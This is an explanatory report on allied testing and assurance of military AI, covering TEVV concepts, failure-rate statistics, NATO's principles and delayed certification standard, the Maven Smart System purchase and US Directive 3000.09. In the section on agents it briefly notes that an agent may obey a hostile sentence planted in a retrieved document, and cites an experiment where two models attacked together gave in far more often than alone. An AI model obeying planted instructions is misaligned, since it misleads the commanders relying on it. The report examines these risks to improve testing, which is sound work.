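# Common Testing and Assurance Standards for Military AI Among Allies

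## Testing and assurance of military AI: the basic terms

Common testing and assurance standards for military AI are rules that allied states share, or try to share, for checking that an AI system is fit for military use. Armed forces use AI to recognise objects in images, sort intelligence reports and suggest plans. When allies fight together, one country's forces may use the output of another country's system, but each state decides for itself which tests a system must pass before its own forces may use it. NATO, the 32-member defence alliance of North America and Europe, has tried to bring these national rules closer together. So has AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and so have some pairs of states through bilateral agreements.

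Suppose two allies, state A and state B, are fighting in the same coalition. State A flies a drone whose camera feeds an image-recognition model, which is software trained on labelled pictures to tell a tank from a truck. When the model marks a possible target, a data link sends the target's position to state B's artillery, where an officer decides whether to fire. If the officer fires, state B will have to answer for what the shell hits, even though state A built and tested the model.

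If the message arrives intact and the guns can use it, the two forces have *technical interoperability*, which means their systems can exchange data and work together. But the officer still cannot tell from this whether the object at those coordinates is a tank. To judge that, state B needs to know how well the model works, in what circumstances, and how that was determined.

### From testing to certification

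Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, separate three of the activities that people call "testing" in everyday speech. Testing produces data on what a system does under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. Someone, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system, weighing the evaluation against operational need, cost and schedule. For example, state A tests its model by running it on 1,000 drone pictures and counts 12 errors. Its analysts evaluate the model by judging whether 12 is too many. Even if they conclude that it is, a general may field the model because the enemy is advancing.

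Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks that it does the job its users need done. A model can pass verification but fail validation, for example, if its specification calls for recognising tanks in clear daylight from 1,000 metres but the drone crews mostly fly at dusk and much higher. Armed forces have long divided testing in a similar way. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written by a committee advising the US Department of the Air Force, describes developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets technical specifications and contract terms, and operational testing, which puts representative crews in conditions as close to combat as possible. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation are together called TEVV.

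TEVV produces evidence for *assurance*, which is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. Assurance is usually set out in an "assurance case", which Richard and colleagues describe as having three parts: a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. State A might claim that its model mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a tank. Its evidence might be results from a test range at home. It then needs an argument for why pictures from that range are a fair guide to what the drone's camera will record at the front. Without that argument, the case can look like assurance even though nobody has examined whether the evidence supports the claim, so an ally reading the file would do well to start with the argument.

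Much of that argument concerns the system's *operating conditions*, meaning the places, targets, weather, users and interference for which a state has tested and approved it. *Certification* is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system meets a stated standard. A certificate is only as informative as that standard, and the body that issues it may have no authority in other countries. A state's *assurance regime* is its set of rules on what evidence it needs, who judges that evidence and who may approve a system.

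### Five layers that share one name

An announcement about allied "AI standards" can refer to any of five quite different things.

| Layer | What it settles | In the artillery case |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | What the state values | "Our AI systems will be reliable" |
| Policy | Who must do what, and who may approve | A named general must read an independent test report before the model may feed any gun |
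| Technical standard | What a system must achieve, in terms that someone can check | In daylight, the model mistakes fewer than 1 civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank |
| Test method | How testers find out | Testers draw 500 pictures of civilian vehicles at random from recent flights, and two analysts label each one |
| Test evidence | What happened | 3 errors in 500 pictures, all in low sun, with version 2.4 of the model |

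The six principles for the responsible use of AI that NATO adopted in 2021 belong in the top row. Agreeing on them does not settle the other rows. Two states can both promise reliability while one accepts an error in every twenty pictures and the other accepts one in every thousand. They can also use the same test method but disagree about who may approve the result.

"Standard", the term in the third row, has a narrower meaning in NATO than in everyday use. NATO's directive on standardization documents (NATO, 2022) adopts the definition used by the international civil standards bodies. They define a standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Under this definition, a threshold that one ministry writes into one contract is not a standard.

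### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose state A shows its model *n* pictures of civilian vehicles and the model never once calls one of them a tank. The true error rate, *p*, could still be above zero, and the question is how far above. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting one picture right is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting all *n* right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual convention is to look for the error rate at which so lucky a run would happen only one time in twenty:

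(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Any higher failure rate would make the clean record even less likely, so this value of *p* is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

Claims of lower failure rates require many more trials. To show a failure rate below 1%, state A needs 299 trials without a failure. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995, and for 0.01%, nearly 30,000. If one failure occurs, the 1% claim takes 473 trials instead of 299. Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high. At that rate, a drone fleet that photographs 5,000 civilian vehicles a day would report about five of them as tanks every day. A state's *safety bar* is the level of performance it demands before it fields a system, together with the strength of the evidence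 it asks for.

The result holds only for the conditions that the testers sampled. If 30 of the 299 pictures showed vehicles in fog, the 1% limit applies to a mixture in which about a tenth of the pictures show fog, and the upper limit for fog alone is about 9.5%, because it is based on only 30 trials without an error. If none of the pictures showed snow, the test supports no limit for snow.

Independence matters just as much, because three hundred frames from one flight past the same parked truck are closer to one trial than to three hundred. The definition of failure also matters. The trials above count a failure when a model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. A model could pass all of them by never reporting a tank, so missed tanks need a separate test.

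### Why weapons testing transfers poorly to learned systems

The same arithmetic works rather well for an artillery fuze. Engineers understand the physics, one fuze from a production line behaves much like the next, and a test result will probably still hold months later. The US Air Force built its test procedure for this kind of object. According to the National Academies, developmental testing came first, and designs that failed went back to the engineers. Those that passed moved on to operational testing and then clearance for use, and testing ended once the system reached full capability. The committee thought that this procedure had served most weapons well for 70 years, but that it fails for AI because nobody designed it with AI in mind.

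Not all AI is hard to test. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats programs that follow human-written rules as ordinary software, for which ordinary software tests are enough. Machine learning is harder to test. Developers show a model many examples and correct its errors until it has developed its own procedure. An image-recognition model can contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, which generally have no plain meaning that an engineer could inspect. Small changes in the input can also change such a model's output sharply. The Department of Defense concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

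A model's behavior depends heavily on its training data. If state A collected its pictures of tanks over dry farmland in summer, the model may have learned to recognize tanks partly by the brown fields around them. Reading the code would not reveal this, and neither would a test set from the same farmland.

The National Academies' committee called it certain that models in service will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. In its example, a model mislabels an object because nothing like it was in the training data, and the wrong label is then used in a targeting decision. In war, enemies create some of these conditions deliberately. An enemy who knows that a camera is being used to find tanks has good reason to try nets, paint and decoys.

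The normal remedy is to retrain the model on fresh data, but this changes the model that the testers evaluated. The committee agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office that, for systems that can lead to lethal effects, a new version with substantive changes needs operational testing before it goes to units. The committee expected larger changes to need more retesting, and later updates usually to need less. One country with one test organisation can manage this, but it is harder in a coalition, where state A may install a new version while state B still relies on a report about the old one. The committee also expected that forward units with poor data links would have to do some retraining and retesting in the field, in which case two drones of the same type could carry different models.

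### Agents

An image-recognition model has the fixed task of labelling pictures. An AI agent, by contrast, is a language model with a memory, software tools and a control loop that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing in its announcement.

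Richard and colleagues examined what could support such a promise. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and identified eight assumptions behind them about the system being tested. They concluded that all eight hold less well for AI agents.

Testers can never try every case, so they assume they can sort cases into classes and try an example from each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends how to move units. It proposes sending a maintenance unit to another support area, and removing the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack starts. A tester sorting by type would class both as reassignments of one unit and let a check of the first stand for the second. An agent's sequence of steps matters as well as its final answer, and the number of possible sequences grows very fast with the length of the task.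 The agent also chooses which sources to consult as it works, so testers no longer control what it reads. It can even treat a hostile sentence planted in a retrieved document as an instruction.

The zero-failure bound holds only if trials are independent. Each step in an agent's run feeds the next, so small early differences spread, and an agent that remembers earlier runs carries information from one trial into another. Linked errors make a test look more precise than it is, so 299 runs without a failure may support a much weaker claim than "the failure rate is below 1%". Testers could wipe the memory between runs, but they would then be testing a different agent from the one the staff will use.

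Memory also makes evidence become outdated without anyone noticing. For example, an agent that keeps a picture of ship movements from one watch to the next gives the new officer its own earlier guesses along with the actual sightings, and these guesses affect what it does later. Because the software version has not changed, nothing in current practice triggers a retest.

Systems that are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined. Richard and colleagues cite a non-military experiment in which two models each gave in to fewer than 3% of malicious requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who used them together succeeded 43% of the time. In the coalition they sketch, each nation's agent reports in ordinary prose to a coalition-level agent, and the certified list of components is out of date as soon as another nation's system joins.

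Keeping an officer in charge of a military AI system is also not enough to assure it. The rate at which officers approve the system's outputs can rise because the system has become more reliable or because approving has become a habit, and nobody can tell which from the rate alone.

Richard and colleagues ran no trials. They inferred these problems from how agents and test methods work, and they relied on public documents, so classified programmes may have dealt with some of them. The point about memory still seems strong because it follows from how agents are built, but the size of the effect in practice is unknown. They propose claiming less, by trusting an agent for one stated role, automatically blocking certain actions before the agent can carry them out, measuring how much its runs vary, and giving test evidence an expiry date. Even the stated role is hard to define. Makers of self-driving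 cars can describe their operating conditions by weather, road type and speed, but a battlefield with an opponent on it is hard to describe with such a list.

### How NATO makes a standard

NATO's main tool for setting common rules is the standardization agreement, or STANAG. *Standardization* (2022), a public NATO explainer, gives ammunition sizes and rail gauges as examples of things allies need shared rules for. A STANAG is a covering document that records member states' agreement to implement a standard, in whole or in part and with or without reservations, to meet a need for interoperability. The standard itself is usually a separate text.

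Under the 2022 directive a STANAG can start with an order from the top of the alliance or with a proposal from any interested party. The responsible committee gives the job to a working group, which has to look first for a suitable standard from outside NATO and may write a new one only as a last resort. The draft then goes to the member states, and each has six possible answers:

- ratifying and implementing
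- ratifying and implementing, with reservations
- ratifying, with implementation at some future time
- ratifying, with implementation at some future time and with reservations
- not ratifying
- not participating

The first four answers all count towards the threshold for bringing the STANAG into force, which the committee sets separately for each document. An ally that has reservations and no date in mind therefore counts as much as one that will apply the whole standard next month. The last two answers amount to abstentions, although a member that formally objects stops the process. Once enough members have ratified, they have ten working days to object to publication. If none does, the NATO Standardization Office issues the document.

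A STANAG binds only the members that ratify it, and they report on their own progress. NATO suggests a list of questions for them to consider, including whether they have certified their implementation by testing. According to the Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO*, members try to implement STANAGs in line with each capability's timeline and their own national priorities.

Reviews must take place at least every five years, which is a long time for AI. The process can move faster. *The 18 month train*, by the British technology trade association techUK, cites STANAG 5665, which members ratified in February 2026, as proof that NATO can keep pace with modern technology. However, that work could build on the commercial mobile-phone industry's existing specifications, and the testing of learned systems has no comparably large body of settled practice to draw on.

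NATO also issues standardization recommendations (STANRECs), which are voluntary, apply only to equipment, and cover useful practices unrelated to interoperability. In the artillery case, the format of the message between drone and guns clearly belongs in a STANAG. It is harder to say whether a rule on how state A must test its model belongs in a STANAG or a STANREC, because state B can receive the message even if no one has tested the model, but may not be willing to act on it.

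### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a separate legal check. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, break international law.

Reviewers usually first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers. They then ask whether it is of a kind that causes unnecessary suffering, whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. For a machine-learning system, the answer on aiming depends heavily on test evidence. To judge whether a gun that relies on state A's model can distinguish soldiers from civilians, a lawyer must know how often the model is wrong and in what conditions.

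A legal review is narrower than assurance. It covers whether a weapon is lawful in its normal, expected use, but a lawful weapon can still work badly. A favourable review also does not make any particular attack lawful, since the commander has to judge the lawfulness of each attack at the time.

The treaty leaves the procedure to each state, sets up no international body to check the result and does not require anyone to publish it. Two NATO members, the United States and Türkiye, never became parties to the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules. Because the duty covers weapons that a state acquires or adopts, a party that buys a system from an ally must review the system itself. The duty is less clear for state B, which has bought nothing and only receives coordinates from software that another army owns.

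## NATO's principles and its planned certification standard

In October 2021 the defence ministers of NATO's members endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy, which included six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI. The principles include promises about testing, but they set no level that a system has to reach. A year later the ministers created a board to turn the principles into something engineers could apply. Its first task was to develop a certification standard, which NATO expected by the end of 2023. As of early December 2026, NATO does not appear to have published it.

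### The six principles

In the 2021 strategy, NATO and its members commit to following the principles in every AI application they develop or consider for deployment, at each stage of its life cycle. This covers software that orders spare parts as well as software that finds targets. The table paraphrases each principle and separates what a person with access to the system and its files could check from what the wording leaves open.

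| Principle | What the members promised | What someone could check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | To follow national and international law, as applicable | Whether a legal review took place | Which law applies, since members have joined different treaties |
| Responsibility and accountability | To use appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | Whether a named person answers for the system | How much care is appropriate |
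| Explainability and traceability | To make AI appropriately understandable and transparent, with procedures for review | Whether records and a review procedure exist | How understandable, and to whom |
| Reliability | To define each use, and to test and assure the system within it for as long as it is in service | Whether a written use case and test reports exist | How many errors are acceptable |
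| Governability | To be able to notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off | Whether the off switch works | How bad the behaviour must be before someone uses it |
| Bias mitigation | To take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | Whether anyone took a step | How much bias may remain |

NATO's six principles strongly reflect five that the US Department of Defense had already adopted, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). NATO's strategy calls the six a baseline, acknowledges that some members have their own principles, and leaves existing national and international obligations unchanged.

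Two of the six principles deal with testing. The reliability principle requires AI systems to have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and to be tested and assured within those use cases throughout their life cycle. In the artillery case, state A would have to write down that its model is for finding tanks from a drone in daylight, and good results on photographs of ships would not count. State A would also have to keep testing the model after it went into service. If it retrained the model on new pictures, it would have to test again, although the principle does not specify how much.

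The sentence ends by including "established NATO and/or national certification procedures" in testing and assurance, so each member can use a NATO procedure, its own, or both. In 2021 NATO had no certification standard for AI, and it began work on one only 16 months later. That left national procedures, for which the principle sets no requirements. A member can have a system certified by an independent laboratory or by the branch of the armed forces that wants to buy it. It can also choose the acceptable error rate, the number of trials and the test conditions.

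State A can therefore certify its model on a tenth of the trials that state B requires, and both will have kept the promise. State A does not have to show its certificate to state B, which does not have to accept it. The word "including" also makes certification only one example of testing and assurance, so a government could reasonably argue that it complies by testing its systems without certifying any of them.

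The traceability half of the third principle has the same structure. It calls for verification, assessment and validation "at either a NATO and/or national level". Traceability would help state B's artillery officer more than any other item on the list, because it lets someone work out which data, model version and test lie behind an output. But the text does not specify who. State A can keep perfect records, let only its own staff read them, and still comply.

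The strategy contains some firmer commitments elsewhere. NATO "will" conduct appropriate risk or impact assessments, or both, before it deploys AI. NATO and its members "should" develop security certification requirements for AI, such as audits that stress-test a system against attack. Future AI test centres are also to develop best practices for members.

### The review board and the missing standard

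On 13 October 2022, ministers agreed to set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB). NATO (2022) announced that the board would govern the responsible development and use of AI and data "across the NATO Enterprise", meaning the alliance's own headquarters, commands and agencies. Each member nominates one person from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board met on 7 February 2023 to start work on the certification standard. According to NATO (2023), the standard would contain quality controls, cover data exploitation as well as AI, and turn the principles into concrete checks, notably on governability, traceability and reliability.

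In its summary of the board's role, NATO describes the planned document as a process standard, which sets the steps people must take, rather than a performance standard, which sets the result they must achieve. A process standard for AI might require a project to name a responsible officer, describe its training data and keep its test reports. A model that mistakes one civilian vehicle in twenty for a tank could pass if its developers had taken and documented every required step. Even the finished standard would therefore probably have left its users to decide how safe a system must be.

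The planned standard could still be useful. If every project recorded the same information in the same order, state B's analysts could find the error rate in state A's file and apply their own limit to it.

However, the board's products must not raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. A project's engineers and testers often disagree about whether a check is necessary, and the summary offers no way to decide.

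Besides the standard, the board was to produce toolkits, and the managers of NATO's AI projects were to complete periodic self-assessments of how well they follow the principles. A self-assessment takes few resources and is done by someone who knows the system well, but that person usually also wants the project to go ahead.

By the end of 2023, NATO had not announced that the standard was ready. In May 2024, an adviser at NATO headquarters gave a public briefing, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), which described the board's job as translating the principles into standards, assessments, toolkits and best practices. Her list of milestones included the board's creation but no issued standard. She said one of the main challenges was that the technology is developing faster than the rules and standards for it.

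On 10 July 2024, NATO published a summary of its revised AI strategy, which aims to accelerate the use of AI (NATO, 2024). The strategy keeps the six principles and adds the goal of having the "key elements" of an alliance-wide TEVV landscape. "Landscape" seems to mean all the laboratories, skilled testers, methods and certifying bodies that members could use. Breaking Defense found the passage on TEVV much more detailed and directive than the brief suggestions about testing in 2021.

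More than six months after the certification standard was due, NATO wrote that it still needed to better understand which testing services, testers and certification functions existed and how mature they were. Only then could it develop "a baseline recommendation of best practices" in testing and certification.

The best public evidence on what has happened since is NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), a web page updated on 30 November 2026. Its timeline of milestones shows that the board met in February 2023 to start developing the standard. No later entry mentions the standard's completion, although the timeline includes items as minor as a catalogue of new products. The page still describes the board as the focal point of NATO's efforts to govern AI.

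An omission from one page is weak evidence, and the standard may exist as an internal document. Member governments, which can all nominate someone to the board, may know more than the public does. But NATO does publish some texts of this kind. In August 2025, it announced a public version of its Data Quality Framework, which gives guidance on a closely related subject (NATO, 2025). Companies that want to build to NATO's certification standard, and researchers who want to judge it, currently have no public text to work from.

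### What binds NATO and what binds its members

According to the summary of the board's role, NATO's own bodies "will ensure compliance" with the certification standard once the board has issued it, while member states "may choose" to use the toolkits. The board passes what it learns to national governments, which can decide whether to use it.

NATO members committed to the principles in 2021, but that commitment is political. Members did not ratify it as they would a STANAG, and they do not have to report on how they are carrying it out. If the board issued its standard in the form NATO has described, the 32 national assurance regimes could stay as they are.

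The duty on NATO's own bodies also begins only when the certification standard is in place ("once issued"). Until then, a NATO command that buys an AI system has the six principles, the promise of a risk or impact assessment, and the self-assessments.

Some organisations linked to NATO have adopted the principles without waiting for a standard. The NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund with EUR 1 billion from 24 member states, invests in start-ups whose products have both civilian and military uses. The fund reprints the six principles in an appendix to its responsible investment strategy (NIF, 2026), which gives start-ups a reason to read them before they have a military customer.

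### DIANA's test centres and the new ranges

Much of any NATO TEVV landscape will consist of facilities that already exist. The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO agency, runs competitions for start-ups and helps the winners develop their products. It offers them access to a network of test centres in member states. In March 2024 DIANA expanded the network from 90 centres to 182. Together with DIANA's accelerator sites, where start-ups get training and advice, the network now covers 28 countries.

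In the 2021 strategy, NATO wrote that national AI test centres "could" support its ambitions under DIANA. By 2024, it wrote that the TEVV landscape "will" use the DIANA network. NATO also wrote that Allied testing facilities need to be able to determine whether an AI application can be used safely and in accordance with the principles.

A test centre can produce evidence about a model by showing it a thousand pictures, jamming its data link, or trying it in fog, but its staff need criteria to determine whether the model is safe to use. The certification standard was the obvious place for at least some of those criteria. Without shared criteria, one centre might count both missed tanks and false alarms while another counts only false alarms, and the same model would get two different scores. The size of the network does not solve this problem. The network also offers less AI testing than its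 size suggests, since DIANA supports many kinds of technology and a centre for underwater sensors may have no way of testing a language model.

DIANA is built around start-ups, too. An armed force that buys from an established supplier may never deal with one of its centres.

More recently, NATO has worked on shared test ranges. In June 2025 Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden signed a letter of intent to create a network of them, and there are now five pilot ranges. The Latvian range, for uncrewed systems, held its first TEVV campaign at the Sēlija training area from 9 to 13 March 2026. Companies from member states and Ukraine took part, along with military users and officials (NATO, 2026). The site has room for fast, high-flying interceptor drones and for open-air electronic warfare. Latvia reserved five weeks for such campaigns in 2026, with the fifth listed for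 7 December (NATO, 2026). Ukraine's part in this work is growing. In October, NATO (2026) announced an agreement under which DIANA and Ukraine can develop and test technologies together.

These campaigns test drones and defences against drones. Some of the products may contain AI, but NATO's account of the March campaign does not mention AI and gives no results. A shared range could still help with AI assurance in a way that shared principles cannot. Heavy jamming is hard to reproduce indoors, and many countries restrict it outdoors because it disrupts civilian radio. If officials from several states watch the same trial under the same jamming, they will at least have the same evidence, even if they use it differently.

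NATO's leaders have also promised approvals in the alliance's name. Under the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which they endorsed in June 2025, members aim to bring new products into their armed forces within 24 months at most. One of the plan's tools is "NATO standards of approval that build trust". In July 2026 the leaders announced a marketplace for counter-drone systems that are to be "NATO-tested" and "NATO-compatible". NATO's page does not specify which tests a product must pass to be called "NATO-tested".

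### A real purchase: Maven Smart System NATO

Since adopting the principles, NATO has bought a large AI system that its own commands use. The part of the framework that binds NATO therefore applies to the system, which makes this purchase a better test of the framework than a member state's purchase would be.

The system is Maven Smart System NATO, made by the American company Palantir. The name comes from a US military project to find objects in surveillance video. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) describes a broader spin-off, created in 2021, that draws data from many secret and public sources into one searchable database. A staff officer can use it to look up a friendly unit's supplies or targeting data on an enemy without going through several incompatible systems. More recent versions include large language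 models. NATO's uses for it include combining intelligence, targeting and planning.

The purchase took only six months from stating the requirement to completing the deal on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the announcement by NCIA, the NATO agency that bought the system. NCIA expected Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, to start using it within 30 days of the April announcement. In the announcement, NCIA wrote that commanders would be able to use AI "safely and securely", but did not mention the Principles of Responsible Use, the review board or any test of the AI.

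Later reporting partly explains how NATO satisfied itself that the system works. Rozouvan (2025), in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, found that the members had agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition. A representative of NATO's military headquarters told her that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member countries and contributing to real operations. This is some evidence that it works, since nine armed forces would probably have noticed a system that kept failing outright. They would be less likely to notice one that left an important report out of one summary in fifty, because people reading the summary would not know the report existed.

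NATO could have checked Maven more formally at its yearly interoperability exercise in mid-2025. An official told Rozouvan that NATO would demonstrate Maven there but, for technical reasons, would not officially test it. Even a pass would have shown only technical interoperability.

Staff first used Maven in a NATO exercise in May 2025. That August, Joint Warfare Centre (2025), NATO's account of a training course for the system, reported that Colonel Arnel David, who leads the team responsible for Maven, expected Steadfast Duel, a large exercise later that year, to be the command's first real test of the technology. The first real test therefore came months after the purchase, when the system was already in use. That order has some merit, because a big exercise makes real headquarters staff use the software under time pressure, much as operational testing is supposed to do. But an exercise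 measures error rates only if someone knows the right answers in advance and compares them with the system's output, and NATO has not said publicly whether anyone did.

By March 2026 Maven was running at NATO's military headquarters and at one of its three joint force commands. The deputy commander of another, which was about to receive Maven, said NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). He also urged care over how data enter and leave the system.

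Maven reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that the system had met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements and gained full security accreditation for classified networks. Colonel David called this full authorisation to use the system for everything, including missions.

Security accreditation is demanding, and it generally means that a responsible authority has accepted the risk that a system will leak secrets or let intruders in. It does not establish whether a language model summarises an intelligence report correctly. The other half of the announcement might cover accuracy, because the command's requirements could include limits on errors, but those requirements are not public.

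The system also keeps changing. *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes a team of eight people behind the project. Palantir supplies the software and the models, and military staff build their own applications on top. AFCEA put the number of new applications at just under 50, and Colonel David expected hundreds of people to be building more by the end of the year. On a plain reading of the reliability principle, each application that uses AI needs its own defined use case and tests. Checking them all would be a heavy workload for eight people. NATO may well have given the job to someone else, but it does not appear to have published how it handles this.

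In October 2026, Ukraine reported restrictions on its use of Starshield, a military satellite service that runs on the American company SpaceX's Starlink network, and Europeans asked whether someone could cut off NATO's software in the same way. Palantir answered that the system has no "kill switch" (Euronews, *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’ after Starlink row*, 2026; Gray, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*, Reuters, 2026). In an assurance case, that answer is a claim by the supplier, and the evidence for it would be something like an independent inspection of the software and of how it receives updates. The governability principle is of little help because it concerns the users' ability to switch a system off, not a supplier's.

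The 2021 strategy promised a risk or impact assessment before NATO deployed AI, and the board's role included self-assessments by project owners. NATO does not seem to have published even a statement that either took place for Maven. This does not show that NATO tested Maven badly. Much of the evidence would rightly be secret, because an enemy could use it to learn which vehicles a system tends to miss.

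### Are the principles too loose?

NATO takes decisions by consensus, so any member can block a text. Every number in a document gives some member a reason to object, and members might never have agreed on a strategy that set error rates. They also have different legal obligations. Most European members answer to the European Court of Human Rights, while the United States and Canada do not. A phrase like "national and international law, as applicable" lets all of them sign without changing their legal position. NATO officials still speak in these terms. When Maven reached its June milestone, the assistant secretary general for digital transformation, in the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), praised data sharing under common standards "while respecting national sovereignty".

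Loosely worded principles also last longer. ChatGPT appeared a year after the first strategy, and in 2024 the members could apply all six principles to language models. A 2021 limit on how often a system misidentifies tanks would not have helped anyone judge a chatbot's summary of an intelligence report. And since the principles cover every application, a single error limit would have been too strict for ordering spare parts or too lax for choosing targets.

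Critics respond that a principle has little effect if nobody can check whether it is followed. In *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Ian Reynolds and Yasir Atalan, researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, argue that each of the six principles needs detailed guidance from NATO. They expect this to be difficult because members differ in their ethical views, the threats they see and their infrastructure. They add that the alliance "has no enforcement mechanism for AI standards".

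NATO has no power to punish a member that ignores a standard, and its members seem unlikely to give it that power. But the lack of anything to check seems to me a more serious problem for allies who want to trust each other's systems. If state A had to report a model's error rate to its allies in an agreed form, state B could use that number to decide against using the model, without any enforcement. At present, anyone could check little more than whether a document exists, so even a report of a test on ten pictures would be enough.

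The two sides conflict less than they seem to. Principles can stay loose if the layers below them are strict, and NATO originally planned it that way, with ministers agreeing on the values and the board supplying the checks. The case for loose principles was therefore strong in 2021, when the checks were supposed to follow within about two years. It is weaker now that the certification standard appears, from public information, to be almost three years late. The European Union has also been working on the layers below the principles, in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025).

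The case against a common safety bar is weakest for the systems that NATO runs itself. Differences in national law and threat assessments are good reasons not to impose one bar on 32 armed forces, but they are not reasons against setting one for Maven, which has a single buyer and a single operational command. Secrecy may rule out publishing the error rates, but NATO could say which kinds of error it measured, who measured them and how large a software change triggers a new test without revealing much to an enemy about the system's errors.

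## How the United States tests and approves military AI

NATO's principles leave most certification to national procedures. In the United States, a new weapon that uses AI goes through developmental testing, operational testing and a legal review. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials under a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a new version of that directive and a standard set of test methods for AI. As of early December, neither appears to be public.

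Suppose the US Army wants a small attack drone with a camera, an image-recognition model and an explosive charge. In one mode, the drone marks possible tanks on a screen, a soldier picks one, and the drone dives on it. In the other, the soldier sends the drone to a valley, where it picks a tank and attacks without further human approval.

### Which weapons Directive 3000.09 covers

The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a soldier is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find the tanks, rank them and choose the moment to fire, as long as a person chooses the target. That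 person can also choose a particular group of targets, such as one formation of tanks. "Any tank of this model" does not count as a particular group, so the drone's second mode is autonomous even if the soldier tells it which model to look for.

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than a rule that a person must approve every attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not support this claim, because it describes weapons that attack without further human input and sets out how to get them approved.

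The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones and any system that is not a weapon, so planning software such as Maven probably falls outside it. Whether it covers the artillery case depends on whether officials treat the drone and the guns as one weapon. State A's drone is unarmed, but its model cues targets to the guns, and the directive lists cueing as a function of semi-autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

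### Testing the drone

The Army office that manages the purchase starts with a test strategy, which sets out what to test, when to test it, and what result is good enough. Developmental testing comes next. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook gives government test teams non-binding guidance on this stage.

One piece of advice is to bring testers in while developers are still building the model. If a tester notices only a year later that all the training pictures were taken in summer, the Army may have to pay for new pictures and another round of training.

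The guidebook also asks testers to check that they could run the tests a requirement implies. A requirement that the drone attack the wrong vehicle less than once in 10,000 attacks is testable in principle, but no army will fly the nearly 30,000 faultless attacks needed to show that the drone meets it. A tester could instead propose testing the image-recognition model on recorded pictures, which are cheap, and using a few dozen live flights to check the rest of the drone.

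A third suggestion is to add formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what software can do. An engineer might prove that the navigation code never steers the drone across a boundary on a map. Formal methods are much less help in checking that software can recognize a tank in a picture, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a tank looks like.

The first edition leaves generative AI to later editions, so it offers limited help with the language-model agents that the department launched in June 2026.

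Operational testing comes next. Directive 3000.09 requires the tests to show that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a team playing the enemy should try to fool or jam the drone. The drone must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for instructions. These requirements cover semi-autonomous weapons too, and they apply whichever purchasing route the Army chooses.

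Testing continues after the Army fields the drone. Any change needs "appropriate" verification and testing, and a new operating state, such as a new way of searching, needs its own tests. Retraining the model on winter pictures could change which vehicles the drone attacks without adding a new operating state. The retraining would still need "appropriate" verification and testing, but the officials in charge would decide how much testing to do.

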